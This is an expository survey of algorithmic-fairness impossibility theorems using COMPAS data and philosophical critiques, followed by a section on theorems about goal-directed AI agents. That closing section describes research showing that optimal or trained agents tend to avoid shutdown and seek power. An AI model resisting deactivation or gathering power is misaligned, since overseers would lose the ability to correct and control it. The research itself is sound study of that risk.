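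Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN positives, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of true positives is pN(1 − FNR). A share PPV of all flags are right and a share 1 − PPV are wrong, which means that there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. The number of false positives is therefore pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of negatives, (1 − p)N, gives

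FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, only p/(1 − p) can differ between them on the right side of the equation. Groups with different base rates must then have different false positive rates, unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives.

Suppose two groups had the base rates of Broward County's Black and white defendants, and a tool had a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 for both. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers would be:

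| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 510 | 390 |
| True positives | 357 | 273 |
| False positives | 238 | 182 |
| No new arrest | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 49% | 30% |

The group with the higher base rate has more people flagged, and so more people flagged wrongly. It also has fewer people without a new arrest. The false positive rate is the first number, wrong flags, divided by the second, people without a new arrest, so both differences make it higher for that group.

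The tool's designer can shift the gap from one error rate to another but cannot remove it. If the positive predictive value stays at 0.6 and the designer brings both groups' false positive rates to 30 per cent, then in the group with the higher base rate the tool will miss 57 per cent of the people who have a new arrest, and in the other group it will still miss 30 per cent.

According to ProPublica, Chouldechova changed how the real scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The share of correct predictions rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants but stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants, so the scores no longer met predictive parity. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

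Chouldechova shows how the gap affects defendants by considering a court that gives one fixed penalty to everyone flagged and a lighter one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties were 18 months and 6 months, COMPAS's error rates would make the average penalty for Black defendants who would not reoffend about two and a half months longer than for their white counterparts. The gap also appeared among defendants with few prior offences who faced only misdemeanour charges, so serious records do not fully explain it.

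The calculation assumes that a flag leads to a harsher penalty. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who receives support, and a false positive may then benefit the person flagged.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no reason to prefer one definition over another, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how to handle the conflict. Officials who have to choose a definition, as Amsterdam's did, therefore need other reasons for their choice.

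The theorem also does not imply that the gaps must be large. In the example above, base rates of 51 and 49 per cent would give false positive rates of 49 and 45 per cent. Better predictions also narrow the gap. With the original base rates, a tool with a positive predictive value of 0.95 and a false negative rate of 0.05 would have false positive rates of about 5 and 3 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem, which limits how closely a tool can come to meeting all three conditions.

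The theorem also applies to human judgment, so it does not show that algorithms are less fair than people. A judge who estimates each defendant's chance of a new arrest is assigning risk scores, just as an algorithm does. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that people have biases that machines do not. An earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tended to predict more accurately than professionals. A court that stopped using COMPAS because of its unequal error rates would probably still have unequal error rates, but they would be harder to measure.

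Finally, the theorem uses the recorded outcome, whether or not it is accurate. COMPAS predicts new arrests, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that police may arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same offence. Part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent would then reflect policing. A tool could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate the difference in offending between the two groups.

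### Whether fairness requires all three conditions

Unequal base rates force a court to be unfair only if fairness requires all the conditions, and several philosophers deny that it does. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) looks for a prediction method that is obviously fair and checks which conditions it violates.

In his example, each person receives a coin at random. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person then enters one of two rooms, also at random. To predict how each coin will land, someone reads its label, uses that number as the risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

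Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates. Each room then has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
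| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The scores are calibrated, but they violate error rate balance, predictive parity, statistical parity and both balance conditions. In each room the two average scores add up to 1, which follows from the proof of the theorem when the base rate is one half. The rooms are at different points on the same line because Room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Yet the method ignores which room a person is in, and nobody could predict better. Hedden concludes that of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

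His conclusion concerns only whether predictions are unfair to people because of the group they belong to. It leaves open whether a court uses those predictions fairly. He also accepts that a violation may be evidence of some other unfairness. For example, a gap in error rates could lead an investigator to discover that a tool relies on a stand-in for race.

Critics can reply that defendants do not come with labels stating their risk. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system but denies that his argument applies to most automated decision systems in use today. It suggests that the criteria might be necessary for some widely used ones. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a randomly chosen room, affects both how people behave and what their records contain. A single counterexample shows that a criterion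 is not always necessary, but the criterion may still be important in a court where the records themselves may be unfair.

Long argues against equal false positive rates by considering the decision a court has to make. If detaining someone needlessly is three times as bad as releasing someone who will have a new arrest, a court should detain a defendant only when the chance of a new arrest is above 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative (releasing someone who will have a new arrest) is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive, which would lower the threshold to between 28 per cent and about 6 per cent.

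Long argues that if mistakes are equally bad for everyone, fairness requires the same threshold for everyone. He uses this to defend calibration. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80 per cent chance of a new arrest for white defendants but only 60 per cent for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would expose Black defendants to twice the risk of needless detention, just as if the judge had openly set a lower threshold for them.

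Equalising false positive rates usually requires a different risk threshold for each group. Broward County would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same chance of a new arrest. Long adds that if the county used the scores to give money to high-risk people, the same rule would make it harder for Black defendants to qualify.

Long also gives the example of a teacher who marks papers from two classes of 30 students each. In one class 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the other the numbers are reversed. In both classes, 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in the stronger class and to 4 of the 10 in the weaker one, so the false positive rates are 10 and 40 per cent. Long thinks a student in the weaker class who wrongly received a B can complain about the mistake, but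 not that the marking was unfair to that class.

Only the B grades in this example are equally reliable in both classes, although Long calls the marking calibrated. On his numbers, an A is right 18 times out of 20 in the stronger class and 6 times out of 10 in the weaker one. Making the A grades equally reliable as well would not help the student, because if an A were right 90 per cent of the time in both classes, the weaker class's false positive rate would rise to about 49 per cent.

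The example works best if the teacher marks each paper without knowing which class it came from. The student's paper would then have received the same grade in either class, so the 40 per cent reflects the mix of papers in his class, not a risk that the class imposed on him. A defender of equal error rates could answer that we should compare the treatment of precisely those people who deserved an A. The two sides disagree about whether fairness means treating people alike when they look alike at the time of the decision, or when they turn out alike afterwards.

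Deborah Hellman takes a position between these two. According to Hedden, she argued in 2020 that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates may be evidence of unfairness but does not prove it. The difference may mean that someone gave more weight to avoiding one kind of mistake for one group than for the other. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hedden's coin example does not refute this view, since a fair method can produce misleading evidence. But different base rates can also change the ratio when everyone faces the same threshold, so the COMPAS figures alone do not show that anyone valued the two groups differently.

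A tool can be calibrated for one way of dividing the population but not for another. In ProPublica's data, 61.2 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women with that rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. No imperfect tool can be calibrated for every possible group, because one such group consists of everyone who will have a new arrest, and calibration for that group would require giving every member a score of 1.

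Calibrating a tool for men and women may also require giving it each person's gender, although many people think fairness means ignoring gender. Hedden recognises this tension and illustrates it with unlabelled coins. If everyone in one room had a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads and everyone in the other had one with a 30 per cent chance, only a method that used the room as an input could be calibrated. If he had to choose, he would give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

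Long and Hedden both acknowledge that calibration is not enough to make a tool fair. A lender could ignore income and give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the same score, based on the average risk of default there. The scores could be calibrated, but the lender would turn away reliable borrowers it could easily have identified. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) question calibration in a different way, by proposing a weaker condition that can hold alongside equal error rates.

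All of these criteria compare groups, so a tool that misjudged half of all defendants could satisfy error rate balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the debate also includes complaints that do not depend on how anyone else fares. A person jailed needlessly has such a complaint even if the court makes that mistake equally often for every group.

Long and ProPublica could still agree on a policy. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention harms Black defendants and their communities more than it harms others, and that this might justify a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants. A higher threshold would also lower their false positive rate and narrow the gap that ProPublica found. But Long would defend the policy by the harm it prevents, and would set the threshold on that basis even if the false positive rates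 remained unequal.

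## What later theorems and data changed about the conflict

The original results assume that measures must match exactly, that one output has to meet every condition, and that people behave the same way whatever rule an agency adopts. Few agencies meet all three assumptions. Researchers have since dropped them one at a time and found ways to avoid the conflict, most of which require giving up something else.

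### Small gaps instead of none

In the approximate version of their theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues let a tool miss each of the three conditions by a small proportion ε, so that one group's average score could be, say, 1 per cent higher than the other's. They proved that this is possible only if the groups' base rates differ by at most f(ε), or if people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

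f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1 per cent, f is about 0.105. Broward County's base rates differed by 12 percentage points, so a tool there would have to give people who were later arrested an average score of almost 0.9. For a tolerance of 5 per cent, f is 0.32, and the theorem as stated no longer rules anything out in Broward County. An intermediate step in the proof gives a stricter bound, which would still require an average score of about 0.67.

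Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how much room a tool has to satisfy three fairness measures at once if each may differ slightly between groups. The measures were the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right, and the allowed difference was set in percentage points. For example, two groups might have base rates of 51 and 39 per cent. If a tool misses 35 per cent of the people with a new arrest in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, and 75 and 70 per cent of its flags are right, its false positive rates are 23 and 19 per cent. All three measures then agree to within five points. If only 65 and 60 per cent of the flags were right, the false positive rates would be 36 and 30 per cent, which exceeds the five-point margin.

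Bell and colleagues counted how many such combinations are arithmetically possible when every rate is a whole percentage. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 with no margin and 199,314 with a margin of ten points. With a margin of five points, they found many as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

These counts include many useless tools, which is easiest to see in a version that replaces positive predictive value with accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. With a margin γ and base rates that differ by d, a tool qualifies if its false positive and false negative rates are within 2γ/d of each other. For a five-point margin and a 20-point difference, 75 per cent of all possible pairs of error rates qualify. A tool that flags people by tossing a coin qualifies because both its error rates are 50 per cent.

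Bell and colleagues also used five real data sets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school records, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and American census surveys. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. For each one, an optimisation program searched for a list of people to flag, with at most 70 per cent of the flags correct, on which all three measures nearly matched. It found a workable list size in all but three cases. Some of the results were:

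| Outcome and groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| German exam, rural and urban students | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, male and female students | 11% and 4% | None |
| Maths exam, rural and urban students | 40% and 28% | 5–90% |
| Travel time, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5–10% |

The search was easier when base rates were near 50 per cent, so it succeeded for travel time but failed for the German exam, although the gaps between groups were similar. The diabetes result is less impressive than it looks. The list flags 10 per cent of the patients, and 70 per cent of those flags are correct, but it finds only 11 per cent of the people with the condition. The groups' error rates are close mainly because the list misses almost everyone with the condition in both groups.

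More importantly, the program knew every outcome when it chose the list, but a county deciding whom to release does not know who will be arrested next year. The experiment shows that fair lists usually exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how a tool would find one. A margin in percentage points can also hide a large relative gap. False positive rates of 10 and 5 per cent are within five points of each other, yet the tool wrongly flags people in one group twice as often, roughly the ratio ProPublica objected to.

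### How accuracy limits the total

Bell and colleagues found more room for fairness when predictions were better. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why. Their equation applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within groups:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (a − b)

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' actual outcomes among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums, with the most weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between score and outcome, where an arrest counts as 1 and no arrest as 0. One group's share of the people who were arrested is *a*, and its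 share of those who were not is *b*.

In ProPublica's data, Black defendants were 66 per cent of the people with a new arrest and 55 per cent of the people without one. Suppose a tool had a mean squared error of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone a score of 0.5. If it were calibrated within both groups, and the gap between the groups' average scores were the same for people with and without a new arrest, Black defendants would score about 0.10 higher on average than white defendants with the same outcome. Halving the squared error would halve that gap.

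The equation quantifies the impossibility result. If a designer changes a tool without changing its accuracy, the total of imbalance and miscalibration stays the same, and the change can only shift unfairness between the two. If the change makes the tool less accurate, the total grows. Elzayn and Goldin observed both effects in models they trained on the COMPAS data, where methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. But opposite gaps cancel in the sum, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

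The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no. Suppose a clinic predicts what share of their appointments patients will miss, and patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The clinic can tell from its records only whether a patient is above or below one half, so it scores those above at 0.75 and those below at 0.25. One group makes up 90 per cent of the patients above one half and 10 per cent of those below, but within each half, missed shares are distributed the same way in both groups. Patients in that group miss 70 per cent of their appointments on average, and patients in the other group miss 30 per cent. The scores are imperfect, but they are calibrated within both groups, and patients who miss the same share get the same score whatever their group.

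This example depends on a sudden jump in scores at one half. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if one group's share of people rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average scores never differ by more than the outcomes they predict. Many tools probably meet the second condition, because cautious predictions tend to stay closer to the average than the outcomes do.

### Calibrated scores and balanced flags

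The theorem applies both conditions, calibration and equal error rates, to the same output. Many agencies produce both a score and a decision based on it. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require calibration only for the scores and equal error rates only for the decisions.

Suppose a tool can flag 60 per cent of the people with a new arrest and 30 per cent of the others in both groups, and the court's threshold is 0.5. The tool's designer can then replace its original scores with two for each group, one for everybody it flags and one for everybody else. Each new score is the share of those people who have a new arrest:

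| Of 1,000 people | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 453 | 417 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 306 | 234 |
| Score of flagged people | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Not flagged | 547 | 583 |
| Not flagged, with a new arrest | 204 | 156 |
| Score of people not flagged | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |

The scores are calibrated, and applying a threshold of 0.5 to everyone produces equal error rates for both groups. A judge who also knows each defendant's group has no reason to apply different thresholds, since a score means the same for both groups.

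This works only if flagged people in every group have at least the threshold risk and everyone else has less. With these base rates, a court that detains people only above a 75 per cent risk would need a much better tool, one that flags people with a new arrest at least 4.7 times as often as people without one. Richer data make the condition easier to satisfy. Reich and Vijaykumar removed the error gaps from COMPAS in this way while keeping its scores calibrated. In a lending example, their method produced more profit for the lender and more loans for creditworthy applicants than leaving out sensitive information did.

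Flags are still right more often for one group than the other, 68 per cent of the time against 56. The simple version in the table also discards information, because a defendant just above the threshold gets the same score as the riskiest person in the group. Reich and Vijaykumar reduce this loss by searching for the most accurate scores that meet both requirements.

An agency may care more about whether a flag means the same thing for every group. Even when scores are perfectly calibrated, applying a threshold usually makes flags more reliable for one group than another. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) give a method for finding the best decisions that have equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates across groups. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. The method works out which pairs of these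 two values are possible for each group, then chooses the best pair that all groups can reach. Reaching it may require some random decisions.

Hedden's example of two rooms of people with biased coins shows the harm this can do. In Room B, whose coins have a 60 or 40 per cent chance of heads, a prediction of heads can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. Room A's coins are easier to predict, so the method has to make the predictions there worse. It predicts heads for a random 63 per cent of the people whose coins have a 75 per cent chance of heads, and for a random 30 per cent of those whose coins have a 12.5 per cent chance. Accuracy in Room A falls from 80 to 60 per cent, and nobody in Room B benefits. Such a rule would be hard to defend to someone with a low-risk coin who lost a place because of it.

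### When people respond to the rule

Base rates can change if people change their behaviour in response to a rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a requirement before an algorithm classifies them. For example, a tax office might exempt taxpayers who appear honest from an audit. Honesty costs each person some amount c, which is negative for people who would rather be honest anyway, and an exemption is worth r. If honest people have a 70 per cent chance of an exemption and dishonest people have a 30 per cent chance, a person will be honest if c is at most 0.4r.

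Suppose costs in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Without any reward, 50 per cent of the low-cost group and 16 per cent of the high-cost group are honest. If the exemption is worth 2.5 to everyone, the figures are 84 and 50 per cent. If it is worth 2.5 to the low-cost group and 5 to the high-cost group, 84 per cent of both are honest. The base rates are then equal, so the office can have equal error rates and equally reliable exemptions across the groups at the same time.

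Penn and Patty prove that a designer can always do this by first equalising the error rates, making some decisions at random, and then adjusting the rewards. But people who receive the same decision may then get different benefits because of their group. If one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, no equal reward will work. If the two distributions cross at a positive cost, an equal reward can work. For example, if the low-cost group had a standard deviation of 2, a reward of 5 would make 84 per cent of both groups honest. If the distributions cross only at a negative cost, equal rewards can equalise behaviour only by punishing honesty.

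The model fits taxes or benefit rules better than medical diagnoses or past crimes, which people cannot change in response to a rule. Applying it also requires knowing how costs vary within each group, which few agencies have measured. Penn and Patty compare unequal rewards to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. But those policies depend on income, and a fine that depended directly on race would be much harder to justify.

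A decision can also change people's prospects without any choice on their part. Lydia Liu and her co-authors modelled this for lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. In a group of 100 applicants, 40 have an 80 per cent chance of repaying and 60 have a 50 per cent chance. If the lender approves only the 40, then 32 repay and 8 default, and the group's average score rises by 8 points. If the lender approves 80 per cent of another group, statistical parity requires it to approve 80 applicants from this one. Half of the additional 40 borrowers default, and the group's average score falls by 2 points instead.

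The rule has harmed the group it was supposed to protect. It would have helped if the lender had been turning away people who were likely to repay, so the effect depends on who receives the extra loans. An audit of approval rates on the day of the decision cannot distinguish these cases.

### Whether a longer checklist would help

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist of fairness tests can guarantee that an algorithm will pass every other test. An agency therefore can't avoid choosing among definitions by testing for many of them, even with some tolerance for each. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The groups have the same average score and the same share of scores above 0.9, but a court that flags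 scores above 0.7 will flag half of the second group and nobody in the first. Adding that threshold to the checklist would catch this difference but miss others.

The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures the vector along one direction, so any finite number of criteria leaves some directions unmeasured. The groups can therefore differ in ways that none of the criteria detect, even if their base rates are equal.

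This makes "unfairness" very broad, since any difference in any average counts, including many that nobody would mind. If an agency cares only about a limited class of differences, a finite list can be enough. The theorem also describes the worst case. When Matsui Smola and Smola applied the most informative criteria to the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after two criteria was too small to measure.

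They also derive a limit on approximate fairness. A tool's signal is its true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom it flags) minus its false positive rate. The gap between the groups' flag rates plus the larger of their two error-rate gaps must be at least the signal times the difference in base rates. For COMPAS, this minimum is about 3.5 percentage points. The actual total was about 45, with 24 points from flag rates and 21 from false positive rates. Very little of that total was therefore unavoidable given the different base rates, although closing the rest could have made flags less reliable for one group.

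### What error rates reveal about a decision

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel question whether agencies should equalise error rates at all. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so the rates can differ even when a decision-maker applies the same risk threshold to everyone. This is because an error rate averages over the whole group, including people whose risk is far from the threshold.

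In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, or 45 per cent. Suppose the police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, COMPAS had flagged none of them, and none had a new arrest. The false positive rate would fall to 805 in 2,795, or 29 per cent. The extra arrests would make the tool look fairer, although it treated the original defendants exactly as before.

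One reply is that a group's distribution of predicted risk depends partly on how much an agency knows about that group, and the agency's own past choices may explain why it knows less about some people. Equal error rates can compensate people for that ignorance. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies this idea when there are few places to give out. It uses equal opportunity, which requires that the same share of people with the outcome receive a place in every group.

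Suppose a hospital has 100 specialist appointments and two groups of 1,000 patients, each with 100 sick people. Good records for one group identify 100 patients, of whom 90 are sick. The other group's records are useless, so each patient has a 10 per cent chance of being sick. To see as many sick people as possible, the hospital gives every appointment to the well-documented group and sees 90 sick people. Under equal opportunity, it gives that group 10 appointments and the other group 90, and sees 9 sick people from each, or 18 in total.

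Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a compromise that counts only the sick people the hospital could reach if it gave all its appointments to one group, which is 90 people in one group and 10 in the other. To see the same share of each, the hospital would divide its appointments equally and reach 45 and 5 sick people, or 50 in total. This is much better than 18, but the hospital would do better still by improving the poor records. The unequal error rates are a good reason to look for missing information, even if the hospital shouldn't rely on them to divide the appointments.

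### What an agency would need to know

An agency with a short list of places could accept small gaps. It would need each group's base rate, and before seeing the results it should set the largest gap it will accept, both in percentage points and as a ratio. It would then have to test the tool on later cases.

Splitting scores from decisions suits an agency that makes one decision at a stable threshold. The agency must know each person's group and be legally allowed to use that information. If a court uses the same scores to set bail conditions at a lower threshold, it must check the error rates again. Adjusting rewards is realistic only where people can respond to the rule and the agency can lawfully vary what a decision is worth. A lender considering any of these changes should also follow borrowers after the decision, including those it would previously have rejected.

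For yes-or-no predictions, better information is the most widely useful option because it reduces the total that an agency must divide between imbalance and miscalibration. But an agency can measure that total only if it learns the outcomes of the people it flags as well as those it doesn't, and a court cannot learn this about the people it detains.

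## Theorems about goal-directed AI agents

Theorems about goal-directed AI agents grew out of an informal argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. A robot that is switched off can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips, so staying on will usually help an agent whatever its goal, and so will having money and information. Philosophers call the conclusion instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Sceptics replied that proponents were attributing human ambitions to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics.

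### Counting the goals that favour survival

The model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. Every state has a reward. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the long-run average reward comes to matter most.

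Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it reaches a junction and can then settle permanently in a warehouse, a workshop or a garden. Its goal assigns rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 per step to the four end states, which can be done in 24 ways. The robot maximises its long-run average reward, so it heads for whichever end state has the reward of 10. In 6 of the 24 assignments that state is shutdown, and the robot goes left. In the other 18, or three quarters, it goes right and avoids shutdown.

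Turner and colleagues prove results like this by swapping rewards, so they don't have to work out an optimal policy for every goal. For any goal that sends the robot left, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for the warehouse gives a goal that sends it right. Two different goals never become the same goal after the swap, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left.

The argument depends on a symmetry in the environment. The options on the right must include a copy of the options on the left, so that relabelling the states would turn the copy into the original. In the example, the warehouse is a copy of shutdown because the robot stays forever in whichever one it enters. Irregular randomness can break the symmetry. If the robot had a different chance of getting lost on the way to each place, relabelling might not make the options match exactly.

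"Most" also has a special meaning here. It refers to the permutations of a reward function, which are the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. For every reward function, at least as many permutations favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. Turner and colleagues note that this count gives every permutation equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others.

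They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from s onward, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

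An optimal agent does not always choose the action that gives it more power. Suppose a valley road leads to two villages, while a hill road leads to a third village and, by a detour, to the other two. The hill road leaves more options open, but only travellers bound for the third village should take it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the higher-power action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. It is therefore not true by definition that optimal actions lead to more power.

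Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so the theorems apply to it directly. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world.

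### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Decision-makers can tend to seek power even without optimising perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. They call the procedure retargetable if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

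A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man illustrates this with three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an agent that maximises utility will choose death. Swapping death's utility with that of either fruit will make the agent choose that fruit. The agent survives in four of the six possible permutations of these utilities.

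The general theorem applies when each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to survival, and no two settings that lead to death share any of these rearrangements. At least n times as many settings then lead to survival as to death. In Pac-Man n is 2, and for the delivery robot it is 3. The theorem also covers unintelligent procedures, such as a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only for 1, where n is 5. It does not cover a rule that always chooses death.

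Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will make it leave. They similarly argued in 2022 that training agents was not yet dangerous because the agents could not learn the complicated plans needed to keep their designers from turning them off, even where such plans would have served the agents' goals.

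The result also depends on what the goals assign rewards to. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions and may reach a point where it will die unless it climbs down a ladder at once. If goals assign rewards to final outcomes, most of them favour climbing down, since a living player can reach more outcomes. If they reward the first action itself, four fifths of the permutations favour some other action, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that are retargetable only over actions as less worrying, but also less useful.

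Turner has since become more critical of his own approach. Training uses reward to adjust an agent's neural network, which does not necessarily produce an agent that seeks reward. He came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. He still thought the later theorems were informative about agents that choose actions based on their consequences.

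### Whether a count of goals predicts behaviour

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes what follows from the theorems. He argues that even if power would help most agents, they may not pursue it, because agents care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which goes well beyond avoiding shutdown. "Power" in the theorems also means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want for a purpose such as saving whales.

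His most damaging objection concerns how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the delivery robot's designers replace shutdown with a group of nine connected states that the robot can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. There are now twelve end states, and nine are harmless. By the same count as before, three quarters of permutations send the robot to count sheep.

Thorstad calls this group of states Dreamland. If counting permutations is a good guide to behaviour, designers can easily make agents safe. But a sensible agent might see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and we can infer little about shutdown from the original count either.

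A defender could reasonably reply that the worrying goals concern the world outside the robot and would give all nine states the same reward. Treating the nine as one state restores the original result. But the conclusion then depends, as in Montezuma's Revenge, on which differences between states matter to an agent's goals, and counting permutations cannot determine that.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent from the count. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the permutations of these values would make him prefer a crime. But he could not easily have ended up with such values, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous. He thinks that a superintelligent AI with imperfect training could still learn that shutting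 down is better than disempowering humanity.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Much of the disagreement is therefore about training, which their model leaves out.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by considering only training-compatible goals, those for which the agent's behaviour was optimal in every state it visited during training. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of reaching either the coin or the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

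Suppose the agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can never return to a state it saw in training. Nothing in training depended on the rewards for these new states, so swapping those rewards produces another goal compatible with training. In this version of the model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly.

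Krakovna and Kramar take a goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. The swap makes the agent avoid shutdown if its discounted visits to that state add up to more than one. For example, a charging point that the agent can visit every ten steps meets this condition if the discount factor γ is above about 0.93. If n states meet the condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties, which is three quarters for three states and 99 per cent for 99.

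This result only partly answers the complaint that the earlier theorems ignored training. It holds only if the agent learns something like a goal, no reward is negative, and the new situation is cut off from everything the agent saw in training. Negative rewards are excluded because an agent penalized at every step might choose to stop.

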